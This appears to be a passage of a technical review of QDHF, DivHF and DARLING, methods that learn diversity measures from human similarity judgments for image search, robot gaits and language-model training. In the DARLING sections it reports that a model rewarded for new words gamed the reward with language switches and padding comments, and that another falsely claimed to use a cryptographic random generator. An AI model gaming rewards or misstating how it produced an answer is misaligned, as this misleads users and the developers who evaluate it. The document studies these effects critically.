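The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, which turns an array of 16,384 random numbers into a picture based on a text prompt. QDHF did not change the model and instead searched over these numbers. It measured quality with the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches the prompt. The archive had 400 cells.

As a baseline, Ding and colleagues generated 2,000 random pictures per prompt and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. For a second baseline, meant to spread the pictures out, they repeatedly drew 100 random arrays and used the one farthest from the previous choice. The table shows averages over 100 prompts about a single subject, using DreamSim to measure the distance between pictures.

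| Method | CLIP score | Mean distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, best 400 | 67.64 | 0.405 |
| Random pictures with spread-out arrays | 67.87 | 0.412 |
| QDHF | 68.47 | 0.517 |

QDHF's pictures are 28% farther apart and match the prompt at least as well. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the bears get smaller along one axis of the archive and the landscape changes from rocky to green along the other, although nobody had named size or landscape as a feature.

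The second baseline barely tests whether the model has a strong bias toward similar pictures, though Ding and colleagues take its failure as a sign of one. In 16,384 dimensions, random arrays are all about equally far apart, so the farthest of 100 is only about 1% farther away than the average one. The paper also gives the baseline's starting numbers as uniform between 0 and 1, whereas Stable Diffusion normally starts from Gaussian noise centered on zero. Random pictures made in the usual way might have been more varied.

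The researchers then showed people two grids of 16 pictures, one from each method, without saying which was which. They collected 50 evaluations for each of the 100 prompts.

| Question | QDHF | Random pictures | Cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |

For the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most users found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Ding and colleagues infer from users' comments that people sometimes prefer a set of images that stays close to its subject.

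Variety also helped with prompts that combine two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". Image models often give the car the clock's color. People judged QDHF's set more accurate in 52.8% of evaluations and the baseline's in 40.6%. The CLIP scores barely differed (71.77 and 71.58), so the automatic quality measure missed errors that people could see. An archive that relies on such a weak quality score will have wrong answers in some of its cells.

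### Simulated judges and an unchanged model

No person judged similarity during any of the searches. The judgments came from a formula in the arm and maze tasks and from DreamSim in the image task. DreamSim is a much better substitute for people than the formula, because it was trained on human judgments of very similar pictures. But it was trained before the search and stayed fixed, while QDHF's refitting needs judgments about new solutions. If the search produces a kind of picture that NIGHTS doesn't cover, DreamSim's judgments may be wrong, and no person is there to correct them.

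That seems to have happened with the prompt "an image of urban downtown". QDHF produced both day and night scenes, but Ding and colleagues say the variety isn't apparent, and they suspect that DreamSim doesn't generalize well to cityscapes. Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim relies heavily on foreground objects, which a skyline may not have.

The mean distance of 0.517 was measured with DreamSim, whose similarity judgments also shaped the archive's axes, so any difference that DreamSim overrates would both steer the search and raise the score. The evaluation isn't fully circular, because the search used a two-dimensional projection of CLIP features rather than DreamSim's own distance. Still, the figure mainly confirms that the search produced the kind of variation DreamSim scores highly.

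The user study avoids this problem because people judged the pictures themselves, but the way the researchers chose the pictures biases the comparison. The baseline's grid showed the random pictures with the highest CLIP scores, while QDHF's grid showed a uniform sample from across its archive. Because the archive is organized by learned differences, a uniform sample from it will look varied almost by construction. A fairer control would have sorted the 2,000 random pictures into the same learned cells and sampled from those. If people had found that grid just as diverse, it would suggest that QDHF's advantage came from the learned measure rather than the evolutionary search.

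The experiment also can't show whether QDHF counteracts mode collapse from preference training, because Stable Diffusion 2.1-base is not preference-tuned and its weights never changed. The paper follows RLHF in learning from comparisons, but the researchers didn't run RLHF. They found that an ordinary image model can produce more variety than its best-scoring random samples contain, and that a search using a learned measure can find that variety. This resembles the gain from asking a language model for five jokes with their probabilities.

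A researcher could test for collapse directly by running the search on a model before and after preference training, with the same learned axes, and comparing how many cells hold a good output. Equal coverage would mean that training had only hidden variety the search can still find, while a drop would mean that the search could not recover what was lost. Language models have no starting array to adjust, so the search would have to change the prompt or the text, and small changes to either can have large effects on the answer or none.

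### Stories, hypotheses and recommendations

Work from 2026 applies parts of this approach to language, with people and models in different roles.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) validates its automatic measure, CDiv, against new human judgments made independently of it. Three people sorted batches of creative hypotheses into groups of similar ideas, and the researchers compared the number of groups with the CDiv score. The rank correlation was 0.92, though over only ten batches. Ding and colleagues could have run the same check on their archives by asking people to group the pictures.

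In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories from each of three methods, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DIVLM | 4.017 | 3.872 |
| DQO | 4.006 | 2.823 |
| DDPO | 1.794 | 2.950 |

People rated stories from DIVLM, the paper's own method, as far more diverse than those from DQO, at almost the same quality, so more varied stories need not be worse. The automatic measure ranked the three methods in the same order but rated DDPO, whose stories were poor, more favorably than people did. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to call a set of bad stories diverse, and that automatic measures should therefore take quality into account.

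If they are right, people's judgments of diversity partly reflect quality. That could have inflated the 66.7% in QDHF's user study, where the same evaluators also said which set they preferred. The astronaut pictures show that people can separate diversity from quality at least sometimes. QDHF's triplet question may be less exposed to the problem because people judge which of two solutions is closer to a third, not how varied a set is. But two bad stories might still seem alike because both are bad.

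*QD-Rec* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to recommendations, with a language model as the judge. A candidate enters the archive if the model finds it novel compared with its nearest neighbors. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but the average embedding distance between its entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that later entries are probably distinct ideas within the range the archive already covers. Average distance changes little when such entries are added, so the language model may well be right to admit them. It may also be admitting entries that differ only trivially, and similarity judgments from the people who receive the recommendations could help determine whether it is.

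## Diversity from Human Feedback: asking which pair is most alike and which least

In October 2023, the month Ding and colleagues first posted QDHF, *Diversity from Human Feedback* by Wang, Xue and colleagues independently proposed learning a diversity measure from people's comparisons. Their method, DivHF, is meant for tasks such as the video games StarCraft and Dota, where even experts struggle to define what makes two strategies different. People who play alongside AI partners can still tell which partners behave alike.

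The method learns a behavior descriptor, d, a function that turns a solution and a record of what it did into a short list of numbers. Whenever people find x₁ and x₂ more alike than x₃ and x₄, the descriptor should agree:

sim(d(x₁), d(x₂)) > sim(d(x₃), d(x₄))

The learned measure only has to rank pairs by similarity in the same order people do, so nobody has to say how alike two solutions are. Any algorithm that needs a diversity measure could use it, with or without an archive, though Wang and colleagues tested it only with MAP-Elites.

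### Why three solutions

Each query presents three solutions and asks which two are most alike and which two are least alike. Wang and colleagues argue that with only two solutions, a person would have to say exactly how similar the solutions are, which is hard. With many solutions, each judgment would take longer.

Psychologists have long used the same question. Plomp and Levelt (1966) had listeners play three musical intervals and pick the two most similar and the two least similar, to find the dimensions along which people hear intervals. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* (Li, Malave and colleagues, 2016) compared ranking three faces with rating pairs of faces. Ratings are more precise, but ranking may take less mental effort and so give less noisy answers. In the study's data, ranking captured individual raters' judgments better, which supports using three solutions rather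 than two.

The argument against larger queries is weaker. *Slagelse summer school lecture 2* (2016) describes experiments in which crowd workers selected the food images most like a reference image from a grid, for example four out of eight. Each selected image then counts as more like the reference than each of the four unselected ones, so one question gives 16 comparisons. In total, 14,088 questions gave 189,519 comparisons, about 13 each, and the learned map improved faster per dollar. But people can take in a grid of food pictures at a glance, which isn't true of eight stories or eight videos of robots.

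Naming the most and least similar pairs also ranks all three pairs. Take the beach trips A and B and the city trip E, and suppose A and E are short texts and B is long. A rater might call A and B the most alike and B and E the least alike, which puts A and E in between. This answer gives three comparisons, but DivHF trains on only one, that A and B are more alike than B and E. Wang and colleagues explain that people find the extremes easiest to identify.

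Any two pairs drawn from three solutions share one solution, which is B in that comparison. The comparison is therefore equivalent to the QDHF question "is A or E more like B?" A QDHF evaluator has to answer for whichever reference solution comes up, even when it is a close call, whereas a DivHF rater identifies the clearest contrast in the triple, and that answer determines the reference.

### The loss on one triple

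DivHF uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modeling, with similarities in place of rewards:

P = exp(λ · sim(A, B)) / [exp(λ · sim(A, B)) + exp(λ · sim(B, E))]

P is the predicted probability that a rater finds A and B more alike than B and E, and λ sets how sharply P changes with the gap between the two similarities. The loss is −log P. QDHF's hinge loss, written in terms of similarities, is max(0, m + sim(B, E) − sim(A, B)), where m is the margin.

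The table compares the two losses on this triple as training moves E away from B. The values are invented, with sim(A, B) fixed at 0.6, λ = 5 and m = 0.2.

| sim(B, E) | Gap | Hinge loss | P | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 18% | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 98% | 0.02 |

Once the gap reaches 0.2, the hinge loss is zero and this answer no longer affects the descriptor. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the gap wider, but more weakly as the gap grows. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, sim(B, E) − sim(A, B), which pushes equally hard whatever the size of the gap.

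### Four walking robots

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots: the two-footed HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Humanoid, and the four-footed Ant. They wanted a collection of fast gaits that use the feet to different degrees, so that a damaged robot could quickly switch to one that still works. The true measure was the share of time each foot touches the ground.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* trained the descriptor, a recurrent network that reads a run step by step, on 25,000 queries about recorded runs. Every answer came from a formula, as in Ding and colleagues' arm and maze tasks. Here the formula compared the runs' foot contacts. The journal abstract describes the resulting solutions as "more diverse under human preference", but no person judged any of them.

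The first table shows preference accuracy, the share of new triples where a measure ranks all three pairs correctly. Guessing would score one in six, or 0.167. The autoencoder learned its features from the same kind of data without any similarity judgments.

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.171 | 0.246 | 0.365 | 0.251 |
| DivHF, simple loss and simple network | 0.347 | 0.501 | 0.453 | 0.288 |
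| DivHF, simple loss | 0.487 | 0.521 | 0.444 | 0.395 |
| DivHF, simple network | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.261 |
| DivHF | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.719 | 0.312 |

The full method ranks pairs more accurately than the autoencoder on every robot. But its accuracy on Humanoid is low given 25,000 error-free answers. A measure that always got the trained comparison right and placed the middle pair at random would score 0.333. Wang and colleagues suggest that Humanoid is difficult because it has the largest search space of the four. Using all three comparisons that follow from each answer might help, without requiring more queries.

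They then ran MAP-Elites with each learned measure and sorted the solutions into a second archive by true foot contact. The next table shows that archive's QD scores, in thousands.

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 749 | 210 | 26 | 289 |
| DivHF, simple loss and simple network | 1,368 | 227 | 61 | 314 |
| DivHF, simple loss | 947 | 324 | 62 | 363 |
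| DivHF, simple network | 1,071 | 258 | 248 | 334 |
| DivHF | 853 | 354 | 279 | 350 |
| True measure | 2,550 | 700 | 797 | 725 |

Similarity judgments helped on all four robots, but by very different amounts. On Ant, DivHF has about twice the autoencoder's accuracy and more than ten times its QD score. On HalfCheetah, it has over three times the accuracy but only a 14% higher QD score.

### When a more accurate measure gives a worse search

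As Wang and colleagues point out, the methods' average rankings by accuracy and by QD score agree, but the two rankings differ on HalfCheetah. Across the five learned measures, the rank correlation between accuracy and QD score is 0.9 on each of the other three robots and 0.1 on HalfCheetah. Among the four DivHF variants, the HalfCheetah ranking by QD score is nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The simplest variant had a QD score of 1,368,209, 60% more than the full method's 852,532, although it ranked far fewer triples correctly.

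Chance may explain some of this, because searches vary from run to run and the tables give only averages. But there are also good reasons to expect that higher accuracy won't always improve search performance.

Accuracy depends only on the order of similarities, while an archive depends on where solutions lie. Suppose a descriptor gives each run two numbers between 0 and 1, and the archive splits each axis into ten intervals. Dividing every number by ten would change neither the rankings nor the accuracy, but every run would land in the same cell, and the archive would keep only one.

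DivHF's similarity function makes this more of a concern. Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. A gait in which each foot touches the ground 20% of the time, (0.2, 0.2), has a cosine similarity of 1 to one in which each foot touches it 80% of the time, (0.8, 0.8). MAP-Elites would normally put these in different cells. With two numbers per run, training therefore fixes the angle of each point but not its distance from the origin, so it doesn't directly determine part of the archive's layout. That part may often still be reasonable, because when Wang and colleagues plotted the learned space for one task, it looked roughly like a rotated version of the true one.

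*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a study of searches for new sounds, notes that performance also depends on how well the behavior descriptors align with the quality measure. The experiments with wheeled robots in mazes showed this for hand-made features. An inaccurate descriptor for HalfCheetah could happen to keep runs that lead to faster gaits, which would raise the QD score even if they covered fewer kinds of behavior.

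RLHF has a similar problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that accuracy and QD score rise together. But they varied the number of answers and kept the loss and the type of projection fixed, while Wang and colleagues compared different losses and networks. Accuracy may help a developer decide when to stop collecting answers for one method, but it may be a poor way to choose between methods. For that, a developer would need to run the searches and have people judge the results.

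None of the learned measures comes close to the true one, which scores 2.0 to 3.0 times as high as DivHF, and about 2.5 times on average. Part of the gap may come from training the descriptor only once, on recorded runs. Refitting helped QDHF a great deal on the robot arm, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on these robots.

### The cost of 25,000 answers

If a person needs 20 seconds to watch three short clips and answer, 25,000 queries take about 139 hours. Each of the four robots needs its own descriptor, so the total would be about 556 hours. Wang and colleagues list the number of queries among the method's limitations. They compared 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 queries and found that too few can lead to poor accuracy.

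*A View from Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) presents a much larger dataset, with 638,180 human judgments of face similarity. A dataset this large makes sense for faces because many projects can reuse it, but it would be hard to justify for a single robot or one kind of writing task.

Asking a language model to write the descriptor is much cheaper. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to propose four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to write code that extracts information at those moments. The prompt states that the descriptor need not measure performance. Like similarity questions, this separates how behaviors differ from how good they are. Engineers can also read and correct the code.

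A language model could probably write the true measure for the walking robots in a few lines of code, because it is just the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Wang and colleagues needed a task with a known answer to check their method, but people have the least need to learn a measure from comparisons on such tasks. Similarity judgments are more useful for stories, because a program can't get a story's theme from a simulator.

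Knowing the true measure also made it easy to choose the number of dimensions. The learned descriptor had as many dimensions as the true one, a number that a developer working on stories would not know. Doubling the number improved accuracy, but Wang and colleagues don't report its effect on the QD score. They warn that a space with too many dimensions may be hard for people to understand and for a search to fill.

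### One descriptor for people who disagree

Wang and colleagues leave open how to handle people who judge similarity differently. Their formula gives one consistent set of answers, so the problem never arises in their experiments. Real raters might disagree, with one grouping trips by scenery and another by price.

DivHF fits a single descriptor to everyone's answers, much as RLHF fits a single reward. If 60% of raters find A and B more alike than B and E, and the other 40% find the opposite, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when P is 0.6. With λ = 5, that is a similarity gap of only 0.08. The same gap would result if everyone found the comparison difficult and leaned slightly toward A and B, so it doesn't show whether raters were unsure or split into groups that may each see an obvious difference. Recording who gave each answer would make it possible to tell these cases apart and fit a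 separate descriptor for each group, but fitting separate descriptors would require even more answers.

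## DARLING: human-labeled similarity as a reward in language-model training

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a similarity measure learned from human labels to the kind of reinforcement learning that makes language models' answers less varied. Its method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), gives a good answer a higher reward if it differs from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The QDHF and DivHF searches ran without people judging similarity, and neither method retrained a language model.

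### A thousand labeled pairs

The labels come from the 1,000 training pairs behind NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers, and each records whether someone who had seen one answer in the pair would gain from the other. On the 100 test pairs, Zhang and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.81, which means that it scores a random equivalent pair above a random non-equivalent pair 81% of the time. Standard text-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE did much worse, as did two fine-tuned OpenAI models.

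The paper's main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, but its appendix gives 71.0%. Both give an F1 score of 0.811. The test had 100 pairs, so the two accuracies correspond to 21 and 29 errors. F1 is 2T/(2T + errors), where T is the number of equivalent pairs that the classifier correctly identifies. With 21 errors, T = 45 gives 0.811, but with 29 errors, no whole number does. So 79% is probably right, although with only 100 pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%.

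It is also unclear how many people labeled the pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that they did the labeling themselves, but their list of contributions credits it to one author, and they report no measure of agreement between annotators. The classifier may mostly reproduce one person's idea of which answers are the same, which other people might not share.

The original classifier reads at most 512 tokens, which is too short for a pair of long stories. Li and colleagues therefore used the same 1,000 human-labeled pairs to train a new classifier that reads up to 8,192 tokens. It got 78% of the test pairs right, and GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse at the same task. The new classifier is also small enough to run constantly during training. Eight answers per prompt form 28 pairs, so ten passes over 10,000 prompts require up to 2.8 million comparisons.

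### From labels to rewards

DARLING modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

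DARLING works like this:

1. The current model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The classifier compares them and groups the equivalent ones.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other seven answers that it differs from.
4. The algorithm multiplies this score by the quality reward from an ordinary reward model.
5. It subtracts the group's average product from each answer's product and updates the model with the result.

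For n answers, the reward is

r_DARLING(yᵢ) = r(x, yᵢ) · (1/(n − 1)) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other answers, and d is 1 if two answers are not equivalent and 0 if they are. (The paper's notation can be read the other way round, but its worked example settles the meaning.)

That example has four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three other jokes, so they score 1.

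The four trip suggestions from the start of the report follow the same pattern, with two beach trips and two others. The table shows how the diversity score changes their advantages, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity score | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (beach) | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.092 |
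| B (beach) | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.15 | +0.025 |
| C (mountains) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.092 |
| D (city) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.208 |

When the reward is quality alone, training lowers the probability of the mountain trip because its quality is slightly below average. DARLING raises the mountain trip's probability as much as the best beach trip's, and still lowers the poor city trip's.

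The diversity bonus for a kind of answer shrinks as that kind becomes more common. If the model gives a kind with probability p, an answer of that kind has an expected diversity score of 1 − p. Without a KL penalty, training should settle where r · (1 − p) is equal for all the kinds that remain. In the trip example, that happens at 60% beach and 40% mountains, since 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 are both 0.36. The city trip disappears because its score is at most 0.3, which is below 0.36. By comparison, ordinary RLHF with a weak KL penalty gave beaches 96%.

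This improves on the exponential formula behind RLHF, under which a small difference in reward can eliminate a good answer. The classifier also determines which free-text answers count as the same, a step missing from Sinha and colleagues' correction. An entropy bonus, by contrast, also rewards rewordings of the same answer. But DARLING does not preserve variety within a kind of answer. Both beach trips get the same diversity score, so the better one ends up with the whole 60%.

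Like any bonus for unusual answers, it also can't reward answers the model never writes. If all eight answers are equivalent, every product is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Multiplying creates a less visible problem. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 1 to every trip's quality would not change its predictions. But the same change would shift DARLING's balance to 45% beach, 35% mountains and 20% city, bringing back the poor suggestion. If rewards are negative, the product even favors duplicates, because a low diversity score moves a negative reward closer to zero. DARLING puts the diversity score on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not rescale the reward, so the same method could behave differently with another reward model.

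### Chat and creative writing

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which left little besides the reward to prevent mode collapse.

They compared DARLING with quality-only GRPO, DivPO (diverse preference optimization) and GRPO-Unlikeliness. In DivPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt. The most unusual of the high-quality answers becomes the preferred answer, and the least unusual of the low-quality ones becomes the rejected answer. The model is then trained on these pairs with DPO. GRPO-Unlikeliness raises the reward for answers that the model considers improbable.

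In the table, AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted share of answers that GPT-4o rates above GPT-4 Turbo's. The creative-writing column is a similar win rate on prompts from Arena-Hard. EQ-Bench rates creative writing based on comparisons by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column is NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
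|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| + GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| + DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| + GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| + DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| + GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| + GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 | 3.15 |
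| + DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Quality-only training removed more than half of the 8B model's distinct answers. DARLING kept them all and also scored higher on quality. The 8B model's small rise under DARLING, from 5.28 to 5.49 distinct answers, is best read as no loss, because measurements of the same model can differ by more than that. Zhang and colleagues counted 2.49 distinct answers for the 70B model before training, while another measurement gave 2.95. DARLING did add variety to the 70B model.

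Raising the sampling temperature of the GRPO models did not make them match DARLING. Li and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING had the better trade-off between quality and distinct answers at both model sizes.

### Two changes at once

DARLING also differs from the GRPO baseline in that it does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the rewards for eight answers all lie between 2.00 and 2.02, and the differences are mostly noise in the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation would make these differences count as much as real differences on another prompt. Li and colleagues tested each reward with and without the division on the 8B model.

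| Reward | AlpacaEval, with / without | Creative writing, with / without | Distinct answers, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% / 52.6% | 61.1% / 68.1% | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5% / 53.8% | 65.3% / 71.9% | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| Quality × learned diversity | 51.6% / 55.2% | 69.7% / 68.8% | 3.35 / 5.49 |

The headline comparison, 2.08 against 5.49, both adds the learned measure and removes the division by the standard deviation. With the division in both runs, the learned measure raises the count from 2.08 to 3.35. Without the division in either run, the gain is much larger, from 2.28 to 5.49. A likely reason is that when all eight answers already differ, only their quality scores separate them, and dividing by a small standard deviation then pushes the model hard toward whichever answer the reward model happens to score highest.

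Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point quality lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval, and for 7.0 points of its 7.7-point lead on creative writing. The remaining 0.7 points on creative writing are well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Li and colleagues argue that rewarding diversity also produces better answers, but their ablation only weakly supports this for chat. They don't report EQ-Bench scores for GRPO without the division, so readers can't tell how much of DARLING's large lead there comes from the diversity reward.

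On Arena-Hard's technical prompts, quality-only GRPO did slightly better than DARLING, 33.9% against 31.1%. The margins of error overlap, but it would not be surprising if DARLING did slightly worse on questions that need one right answer.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Li and colleagues also tried adding the two scores after rescaling them to the same mean and spread. With addition, the model produced 5.23 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with multiplication, and scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.2%. Results on creative writing were nearly the same. They chose multiplication because it doesn't require rescaling the scores or choosing a weight for each. But multiplication depends on the reward's zero point, and rescaling removes that dependence, so adding may be safer for a developer with an unfamiliar reward model.

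### Learned similarity against counting words

The middle row of the last table shows the result of replacing the classifier with a simpler measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. The simpler measure matched the learned one on quality but left the model with only 3.59 distinct answers. It also didn't produce more varied wording than DARLING, as NoveltyBench's automatic score for distinct four-word sequences was 95.6% with the word-based reward and 96.0% with the learned one.

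The comparison of distinct answers favors DARLING, because the classifier that counts them was trained on the same labels as the one in DARLING's reward. Math is a fairer test. The share of problems solved on the first attempt was 23.4% with quality-only GRPO, 22.5% with the word-based reward, and 26.9% with DARLING. Under the word-based reward, the model learned to add new words without new solutions, either by switching languages or by commenting after its final answer on which steps had been "fuzzy" and how hard the problem was.

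### Competition mathematics

NoveltyBench has no math problems, so Li and colleagues trained a second classifier for math. They collected solutions from eight models and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether pairs of solutions used different strategies. The classifier trained on these labels matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 new pairs. They then trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four competition benchmarks.

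| Model | Training | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

(The text of the paper puts the 14B model's gain on one attempt at 1.90 points, but its results for the four benchmarks average out to 3.9.)

Three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes a score by more than 3 points. OlympiadBench is more reliable because it has 675. DARLING's lead there was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 5.8 for the larger one with a single attempt, and 4.0 and 4.9 points with 128 attempts. Both models solved more OlympiadBench problems in 128 attempts after DARLING training than before training, but slightly fewer after quality-only GRPO, as one would expect from mode collapse.

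These results avoid most of the problems with the chat experiments. A program checks the answers, the reward has a natural zero, and dropping the division made almost no difference to GRPO (23.4% with it and 23.5% without on the 4B model). The gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from the diversity reward. Li and colleagues attribute it to exploration, since training can only reinforce a strategy that the model has tried. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, ordinary GRPO also gets no signal because their rewards are equal, while DARLING still rewards the rarer strategies more.

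But one language model, rather than people, labeled which math solutions used different strategies. The experiment shows that rewarding different strategies according to those labels can make a model better. DARLING used human labels only for chat, where the evidence is weaker.

### Training and testing on the same labels

In the chat experiments, one classifier supplied the diversity reward and another, from Zhang and colleagues, counted the distinct answers afterwards. They are different networks, so one may correctly classify an answer that the other misclassifies. But both were trained on the same 1,000 labels, so if the labeler overlooked or exaggerated a distinction, both will tend to reproduce that error.

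Their accuracy of just under 80% also applies only to answers from models not trained against such a classifier. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the classifier labels as different, even when the label is wrong, so the classifier may be less accurate on the trained model's answers. QDHF refits its measure during the search for a similar reason, while DARLING's classifier stays fixed. Li and colleagues prefer NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers to its quality score because a model can learn to exploit the reward model behind that score. The same concern applies to a classifier used in the reward.

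Li and colleagues' examples show real gains and some doubtful ones. Asked to pick a random animal, the 70B model named the quokka four times before DARLING training. Afterwards it named an axolotl, a narwhal and a quokka twice. Asked for one store that sells leather wallets, it answered "Amazon" four times before training, and Fossil, Coach and Bellroy twice afterwards. They consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but the repeat would be of little use to a shopper looking for a second store. The user had also asked for just one suggestion without the thought process, but each new answer included a list of reasons.

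When asked for a number between 1 and 100, the model went from answering 53 every time to answering 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of these four answers, it claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false. Neither the quality reward nor the diversity reward stopped the model from making this claim.

Language models produce all the quality scores for chat and creative writing. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares automatic scores for 100 pieces of writing with the average ratings of three people. The rank correlation was 0.63 for structure and 0.62 for craft, but only 0.44 for originality. The three people also barely agreed with one another about originality. Li and colleagues used different automatic judges, but DARLING appears to do best on originality. On EQ-Bench,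 the 8B model's biggest advantages over similarly rated models were in being "Interesting and Original" and in avoiding clichés.

Li and colleagues did not have people judge the trained models' answers, and no later human evaluation of them is known. Such an evaluation could be small. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* collected human ratings for only 30 prompts per method, which was enough to show that its diversity reward matched human rankings better than embedding distance did.

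The chat results are limited evidence about mode collapse because both Llama models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The 5.28 figure therefore counts the kinds of answer left after those stages, and DARLING prevented a further round of reinforcement learning from reducing it. Nobody has shown that DARLING would preserve diversity during a model's first round of preference training, or restore kinds of answer that earlier stages removed.

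### Retraining DARLING in 2026

Two other teams have since retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B, each as a baseline for a method of its own. Both found smaller benefits.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested DARLING on NoveltyBench in *Creative Priming*, with 64 answers per prompt. Their method, creative priming, leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write short hints for each prompt, so that every answer starts from a different one. Their table also includes a version of GRPO that multiplies quality by average embedding distance.

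| Method | Quality, out of 100 | Embedding distance (× 100) | Distinct answers, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| GRPO with embedding distance | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 |

DARLING improved quality, but its effect on diversity was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues' classifier again counted the answers. Because it shares labels with DARLING, it should have favored DARLING over methods trained on embedding distance, so the shared labels can't explain the low count.

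This may be partly because DARLING's distance is binary. Once all eight answers in a group count as different, each has a diversity score of 1 and there is no further reward for diversifying, whereas an embedding-based reward keeps pushing answers apart. That would also help explain why DARLING kept its quality while the embedding-based version lost some.

The reward's zero point is another possible cause. Albalak and colleagues gave DARLING the raw scores of a different reward model. For the embedding-based version, they passed the same model's scores through a quality filter centered on −5, which suggests that negative scores are common. DARLING multiplies the score by diversity, so it favors duplicates when the score is negative. This explanation is speculative, because their paper doesn't examine how the scores affected DARLING.

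Their more general explanation, which they call the creative paradox, is that rewarding a successful answer makes it more likely and therefore less novel. As evidence, they enlarged the groups in the embedding-based version from 8 answers to 64, with an added reward for departing from the original model's answers. Distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5 and quality from 77.3 to 69.1. The argument applies less clearly to DARLING, whose bonus for a kind of answer shrinks as that kind becomes more common, and they did not test DARLING with larger groups.

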